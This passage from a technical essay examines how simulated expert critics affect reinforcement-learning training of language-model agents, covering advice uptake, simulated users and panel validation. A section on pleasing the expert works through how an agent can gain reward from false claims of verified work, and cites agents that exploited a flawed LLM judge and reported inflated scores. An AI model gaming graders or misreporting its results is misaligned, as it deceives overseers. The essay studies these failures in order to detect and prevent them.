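The agent may lose some of these gains without the expert. ECHO updates the agent only on attempts made while it can see a critique, and has no separate step to help it internalise the critiques. Li and colleagues don't state whether they removed the expert for their final tests.

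Training both models with ECHO took 11% to 25% longer than training with GRPO. ECHO also ties the expert closely to the scoring system, because the expert is prompted to treat the official score as final. If the airline changed its rules and nobody updated the verifier, ECHO would train the expert to enforce the old rules.

It takes less compute to leave the expert's parameters alone and give it a record of its past errors. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) does this for a critic that estimates whether each step is productive. After an episode, another model labels the steps in hindsight, and the system stores each label next to the critic's original estimate. The critic can then read similar cases before it judges a new step. But a language model also writes the labels, so its errors enter the record too.

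### Pleasing the expert

Some designers use the expert's approval as part of the reward, in addition to its advice. In Critique-GRPO, for example, the verdict at the end of a critique sets the reward. The agent may then learn to satisfy the expert instead of completing the task.

Suppose the reward is V + βE, where V is 1 if the verifier passes the episode and E is 1 if the expert approves. On a difficult request, honest work passes the verifier 20% of the time and gets the expert's approval 30% of the time, so it earns 0.2 + 0.3β on average. A confident but false message that everything has been checked never passes the verifier but gets the expert's approval 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9β on average. If β is greater than 1/3, the false message earns more reward on average than honest work.

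Multiplying the two parts fixes this example, because with a reward of V(1 + βE), approval adds nothing to the reward unless the verifier also passes the episode. The agent can still learn to flatter the expert in episodes that pass, and the fix can't be used for essays, advice and other work that no program can check.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied agents whose only reward came from a language-model judge. The researchers trained the agents with GRPO on problems with known answers and regularly counted the wrong outputs that the judge accepted. They measured the increase since the start of training, so the judge's initial mistakes wouldn't count as gaming. In one check with a deliberately flawed judge, an agent began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another agent produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never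 learned to exploit the flaw.

Agents discover loopholes much as they discover good solutions, by stumbling on them often enough for the reward to reinforce them. A short training run in which the agent doesn't game the judge is weak evidence that the judge is safe, because a longer run or a more capable agent might still find a loophole.

When a simulated expert's critiques mislead an agent during training, the expert's approval typically keeps rising while independent scores stay flat or fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that reported a perfect score on a set of contract-analysis tasks but scored 68.1% in a clean rerun. They were exposed because they had passed a test case that no honest agent could pass. Designers can include such cases deliberately.

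Another remedy is to adjust the judge until it agrees with people, but this can give false confidence. In the same work, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune its prompt, but 51.9% on the full set of 54.

### Good advice that the agent doesn't use

Even an honest, well-informed expert doesn't help if the agent repeats its mistake. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under favourable conditions. A model answered a question, and if it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The model could then try again, up to ten attempts in total.

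The researchers tested five models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score the models would have reached if they had used all the valid feedback. On AIME 2024, even the best models remained 15% to 25% short. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

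Jiang and colleagues classified the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. Depending on the task, they attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from poor feedback. The 100% figures are for AIME and one version on GPQA, where few questions remained unsolved.

The researchers call this "resistance", which may suggest more stubbornness than there was. A model can understand an explanation and still be unable to carry out the calculation. For instance, no model exceeded 20% accuracy on multiplication under unfamiliar rules after ten rounds, while both versions of Claude came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication.

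The researchers couldn't find out why some errors persisted. Neither the models' confidence in their first answers, the familiarity of the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already known to be wrong helped more, but scores still fell short.

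A later test suggests that feedback remains useful and that how much it helps depends heavily on the model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often models fixed a problem in an earlier response. On real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more, but even with feedback it failed to fix nearly half of the problems.

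A critique could also mislead a small agent by quoting its faulty tool call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that recording a failed call and its error message made all six models tested more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before they had seen it. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text, regardless of the error message's content. It may therefore be safer for the expert to describe the right call and leave out the wrong one.

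When an agent ignores critiques during training, its second attempts are no better than retries without them. Li and colleagues tested for this by having the agent retry with and without a critique. Late in training on WebShop, retrying raised the score by 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 points without one, so the agent was clearly using the advice.

The agent had also learned to use critiques better. As graded by another model, it resolved the problem named in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and 90% to 95% later. Training can therefore reduce this failure, but an agent that follows advice more faithfully is also more likely to act on false advice. If a true critique helps as much as a false one hurts, following critiques more faithfully helps only when more than half of them are true. An expert with the average error rates of Mahmud's reviewers would not meet this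 condition in the 20-step episode above.

### Which failures a verifier catches

Reward-only training avoids several of these problems. An agent trained on rewards alone would learn to look up the customer's tier, as long as it sometimes tried this during training, because looking up earns 1 and guessing earns 0.5 on average. Rewards also can't mislead the agent with a false explanation, because they don't include explanations.

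Designers can keep this protection by also running a verifier that the expert can't influence. What the verifier catches depends on whether the expert is present.

| Failure | Verifier scores mentored episodes | Verifier scores a no-expert test |
|---|---|---|
| False critique that changes the outcome | Catches it | Catches it if the agent has learned the error |
| False critique that leaves the outcome intact | Misses it | Misses it |
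| Advice based on hidden facts | Misses it, because the episodes succeed | Catches it |
| Stale advice | Shows that critiques are adding less | Shows slower progress but not the reason |
| Pleasing the expert | Catches it if approval doesn't affect the score | Catches it |
| Advice not used | Catches it | Shows little gain over reward-only training |

The case in the hidden-facts row is the best reason to test the agent without the expert throughout training. The verifier will measure a 100% success rate when the agent has the expert's knowledge of membership tiers, and 50% when the same agent works alone.

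Reward signals also contain errors. A verifier passes an agent that skipped the fare rules and succeeded only because the ticket happened to be business class. Learned scores can also place an error at the wrong step. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a model trained to predict the final reward after each word of a mathematical solution. Its prediction dropped when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it.

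Test programs can be wrong too. Mahmud found that six of the 120 designs that failed their tests were equivalent to the correct versions and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the faults that reviewers seemed to miss. Reward-only training would have penalised an agent for writing those designs, and an expert who defended them would have looked unreliable. When the expert and the verifier disagree, it is worth having a person check some cases before deciding whether to correct the expert or the verifier.

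## How well does a simulated expert stand in for a real one?

Most of the simulated experts described so far were judged by whether they raised the agent's score, but a higher score doesn't show that they advise as a specialist would.

Suppose the airline's agent handles 100 cancellation requests, of which the fare rules allow 20. Without advice, it gets 60 right. When a simulated expert advises it to refuse every request, it does so and gets 80 right. A fares specialist would have refused the 80 requests that the rules don't allow, so the simulated expert and the specialist agree on 80% of the cases. Yet the simulated expert's advice uses no knowledge of fares, and it is wrong for all 20 customers who are entitled to cancel.

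Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both gave verdicts at their usual rates but independently. The simulated expert always refuses and the specialist refuses 80% of the time, so $p_e$ is also 0.80 and kappa is zero.

Training a simulated expert on outcomes can make it less like a real one, because it is rewarded for whatever advice works on this particular agent. In one retail episode, Caddie's expert just dictated the function call, whereas someone training a new colleague would probably have explained the reason for it. Advice a real expert would give can also fail to raise the score, for instance if the agent can't carry it out, or if it concerns how to treat an upset customer and the verifier checks only the booking.

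If the verifier checks everything the designer cares about, the simulated expert's advice only needs to be useful. The advice needs to match what a real expert would say when the verifier checks only part of the job, which is also when an expert's judgement is most valuable.

### How people teach

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold et al., 2020) compared two ways of teaching an agent. Twenty students helped it with Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ten judged the agent's actions as good or bad (evaluative advice), and ten told it what to do (informative advice). The informative group gave advice that was almost twice as accurate, advised on more than twice as many steps, and kept helping for longer.

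Delay may explain part of the difference. A judgement refers to an action the agent has already taken, and the agent may have moved on to another by the time a person responds. By contrast, an instruction to accelerate left usually stays valid for a while. Each group had ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the participants were students steering a toy car, not specialists. But a simulated expert normally avoids errors from delay, because the program pauses the episode until the model has finished writing.

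Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, examined what can go wrong when a program replaces the human teacher. In their game, an agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. The agent follows a direction such as "right" for a set number of steps, then goes back to choosing its own moves. They first tested the agent with an oracle, a program that had a direction for every square and gave it with a 20% probability at each step.

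When the agent followed each direction for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but worse in later episodes. It kept walking into walls while the oracle gave no advice, whereas a person would have noticed and spoken up. With the same five-step setting and just two well-chosen directions, down and then right, the agent finished every episode, including the first, in ten steps. Anyone relying on the 20% oracle might have discarded a good setting.

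Krening and Feigh argue that more elaborate oracles wouldn't necessarily fix this. People differ, so one would need several oracles that contradict each other. A program may also give input that a person couldn't or wouldn't give, and it is unlikely to reproduce people's reactions to the agent, such as frustration. A language model can simulate many different people, which weakens the first objection, but somebody still has to check that the simulations are accurate.

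In the human part of the study, 24 people each trained two agents. One followed spoken directions, and the other learned from spoken praise and criticism. People gave both about the same number of inputs (p = 0.26). The agent that followed directions earned more reward (p < 0.001), and people found it less frustrating (p = 0.005) and clearer about how it used their input (p < 0.001). Tests with the oracle had also favoured this agent, so they ranked the two methods correctly, even though they were misleading about the five-step setting.

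The participants' frustration depended on things like whether they felt powerless and whether the agent acted on their instructions immediately. They didn't mention reward or training time. A real specialist may therefore stop giving advice if it is ignored, as some of Judah and colleagues' users were tempted to do. A prompted model will keep commenting however often it is ignored, so experiments with simulated experts may overestimate how much feedback a real one would give.

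### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers, rather than experts, in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table shows how often GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, behaved in certain ways.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
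|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| use polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. They averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100: four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match and one for how closely the customers' ratings match. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models.

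The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the task easier than people did, probably because they volunteered information early and cooperated when the agent made mistakes. The mentoring experiments on airline and retail tasks also used simulated customers, so their absolute success rates may be too high, though the differences between methods could still hold.

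Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulator can change an agent's success rate a lot. GPT-4o, acting as the agent, had a success rate of 67.0% on 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks, with about 40 people in most groups. The agent's success rates with American participants differed from those with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 percentage points, weighted across levels of difficulty.

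The errors went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The first gap arises partly because the researchers sorted the tasks using five simulated runs of each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

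One simulator also represents some customers better than others. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The most relevant difference for a simulated expert is probably who caused the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only about 24% of those with people, where the customer had usually misunderstood or left something out. An expert trained on simulated failures would see plenty of bad tool calls but too few misunderstandings.

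Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* (2026), the transcript of a talk by the Stanford researcher Yijia Shao, gives a more favourable account. Her group found a high correlation between the types of error in simulated and real collaborations on travel plans, literature surveys and data analysis. Both findings can be true, since the same types of error may be common in both settings even if their causes differ. Shao's group now trains models with simulated users and tests them with real ones, which seems sensible.

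### Asking the model to be more like a person

Attempts to fix these differences with a better description of the role have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the match in success rates got worse. Seshadri and colleagues used a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator represented worst. Both experiments are small, and neither rules out that a better prompt would work.

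Telling a model that it is an experienced fares specialist gives it no facts about fares, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from knowledge that the model already has but wouldn't otherwise use. The role may mainly make the model sound more confident. A designer can test this by giving the same model the same rules and episodes, with and without the role, and comparing both sets of critiques with a real specialist's.

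Models also judge differently from people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more favourably than Zhou and colleagues' participants did, overestimating how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The verifier's rewards also differed from participants' opinions. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

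A customer may be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid, so her opinion isn't the right standard for everything. A specialist would be a better judge of whether the refund was correct, but a simulated expert's agreement with specialists has to be measured separately in each field. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding or clinical work. Error rates measured against a program, such as Mahmud's for chip designs, don't show whether a simulated expert agrees with a real one, because an engineer might well reject a design that passes its tests but is impossible to maintain.

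### Turning people's comments into criteria

To compare a simulated expert with specialists, one needs to know what the specialists care about, and they may find it easier to comment on an episode than to write a list of criteria. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, describe a way to derive the criteria from the comments:

1. A person reads an episode and writes a comment on what the agent did well or badly.
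2. A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each to something the agent did.
3. Another model groups similar points from many episodes into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. A model rates episodes as good, bad or not applicable on each criterion.
5. A model matches these ratings with the points that people made.

Coverage is the share of people's points that match a rating. Redundancy is the share of ratings, excluding "not applicable" ones, that match none of those points. Suppose a specialist writes that the airline agent found the booking quickly but never checked the fare rules. The agent is rated bad at checking rules, good at politeness and good at using tools correctly, and no criterion covers speed. Coverage is then 1/2 and redundancy is 2/3.

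Zhu and colleagues choose the number of criteria, usually between six and ten, that gives nearly the highest coverage with the least redundancy. The best coverage ranged from 60% on a set of social role-plays to 88% on two sets of web tasks. It was less than five percentage points lower on comments the method hadn't used.

Researchers could apply the same two measures to a simulated expert's critiques. Coverage would be the share of the specialists' points that the simulated expert also raised, and redundancy would be the share of its points that no specialist raised. High redundancy wouldn't prove that the extra points were wrong, because a person who writes one quick comment leaves a lot out.

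On web tasks, AutoLibra found common faults, such as poor final summaries (18% of cases), that were missing from an earlier hand-made list of reasons for failure. But because it worked only from text, it missed the agent's trouble interpreting images, which accounted for 25% of failures in the earlier list. A simulated expert that reads only tool calls would have a similar blind spot. Real users commented on one set of tasks, but the annotators for the others were five of the paper's authors, so the resulting criteria are those of careful observers rather than specialists.

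### Changing the rules during an episode

Real specialists work with rules that change, disagree with colleagues, leave things unsaid and run out of time. A model with a fixed prompt won't reliably do any of this, but designers can build much of it into the environment. The hackathon theme's request for changing requirements is a good place to start. In the airline example, it could work like this:

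1. The agent asks for the reservation number and finds an uninsured economy ticket, bought 50 hours ago.
2. It reads the fare rules, which allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and prepares to refuse.
3. A storm closes an airport. The program extends the window to 72 hours and posts a bulletin, which the agent can read with a tool.
4. The agent proposes its refusal. The simulated expert points out that the rules have changed since the agent read them and advises it to check the bulletin.
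5. The agent reads the bulletin and cancels the ticket. The verifier works out the correct result from the rule now in force and returns 1.

The program should store the rule in one place that both the expert and the verifier read, so that they always enforce the same window. The bulletin is just as important, because if only the expert knew about the storm, the agent could not pass a test without the expert. With the bulletin, the agent can learn to check for changes before it acts, which is more useful than learning the number 72.

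Designers also need cases in which the change makes no difference. The table shows the correct action for three uninsured economy tickets.

| Age of the ticket | Window stays at 24 hours | Window extended to 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Cancel | Cancel |
| 50 hours | Refuse | Cancel |
| 120 hours | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that has memorised the 24-hour rule gets five of the six cases right. An agent that follows the rule on normal days but cancels everything once a bulletin appears also gets five right. Both average 83%, which doesn't show what each has failed to learn. Only the separate results for the 50-hour and 120-hour tickets after the change distinguish them.

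Most agent environments wait for the agent to act, which makes it awkward to interrupt. Collaborative Gym, the software that Shao presented, notifies the agent when a shared part of the environment or the agent's own view changes, when a message arrives, or when nobody has made progress for a while. A person can also edit the work while the agent is busy. A simulated expert could interrupt in the same ways.

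Running the same model twice will rarely produce disagreement, since Mahmud's reviewers nearly always repeated their own verdicts. Designers could instead give two simulated experts different responsibilities or information. For example, one might read the insurance clause strictly while the other focuses on avoiding complaints. Designers would then have to decide whether the verifier accepts either answer or requires the agent to refer the case to a supervisor. Shao notes that her group hasn't really tested collaboration with several people at once, so its work offers little to copy.

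A program is probably better than a model at controlling what a simulated expert leaves unsaid, because models tend to say too much. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers gave 4.8 details, such as names and order numbers, per message, while people gave 2.6. A program could hold back certain facts until the agent asks about them. To simulate time pressure, it could limit the expert to two comments per episode, or deliver each comment a step late, as happens with human teachers. Ideally, designers would base these limits on records of real specialists at work. If they invent the limits, the expert may become more difficult without becoming more realistic, like the customer with the added persona.

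### Checking the expert against a small panel

A panel of specialists can review a sample of the decisions the simulated expert critiqued, without seeing its critiques. For each decision, they record whether it was wrong, why, and what the agent should do next. Designers should compare each of these three judgments with the simulated expert's separately, since an expert can identify a mistake correctly but recommend the wrong remedy.

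The number of decisions needed to estimate an agreement rate p to within ±d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p \, (1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the designers expect about 80% agreement and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246 decisions.

| Expected agreement | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81 | 323 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
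| 90% | 35 | 139 |

Zhu and colleagues' checks show how quickly precision falls in small samples. People reviewed three of AutoLibra's steps: splitting comments into points, rating episodes, and matching the ratings with the points. Checking how the points were grouped into criteria would have taken too long. The reviewers looked at 40 outputs per step on each of five sets of tasks, and agreed with 90% to 95% of them on average, depending on the step. The reported margins of error of 3 to 4 percentage points fit these averages, which are each based on 200 outputs. For a single set of 40 outputs with 90% agreement, the margin is about 9 points.

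The formula assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions from the same episode usually aren't. If each episode supplies m decisions and their results have a correlation of ρ, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four decisions per episode and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 246 decisions to 394, so it is often simpler to take one decision from each episode.

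A random sample would also contain mostly correct steps. If one step in 20 is wrong, 246 steps include only about 12 mistakes, and a simulated expert that approved everything would agree with the panel 95% of the time. It is therefore better to measure agreement separately on steps the panel considers wrong and steps it considers right. If the expected agreement is 80%, the designers need 62 steps of each kind for a margin of error of 10 percentage points on each measurement. They could take one mistake and one randomly chosen correct step from each of 62 episodes that contain a single mistake. AutoLibra's annotators spent up to five minutes on an episode. If three specialists each spent five minutes on every episode, they would need 15.5 hours in total. The sample should include some episodes that passed the verifier, to test whether the simulated expert notices mistakes in episodes that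 succeeded by luck.

When several specialists review each decision, their rate of agreement with one another is the fair standard for the simulated expert. If two fares specialists agree 82% of the time, a simulated expert that agrees with them 80% of the time does about as well as a colleague would. Reviewing more decisions can't make up for a narrow panel, though. Three people from one office may share habits that specialists elsewhere would reject. They may also share a mistake with the simulated expert, for example if all of them learned an outdated version of the rules. Including a few decisions with independently confirmed answers helps detect such shared mistakes.

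The result applies only to the version of the expert that the panel reviewed. If the designers change its prompt, retrain it or give it new rules, they need to repeat at least part of the check. An expert that trains alongside the agent, as in ECHO, changes throughout the run, so a panel that reviews it only at the start could miss most of what the agent learned from it.
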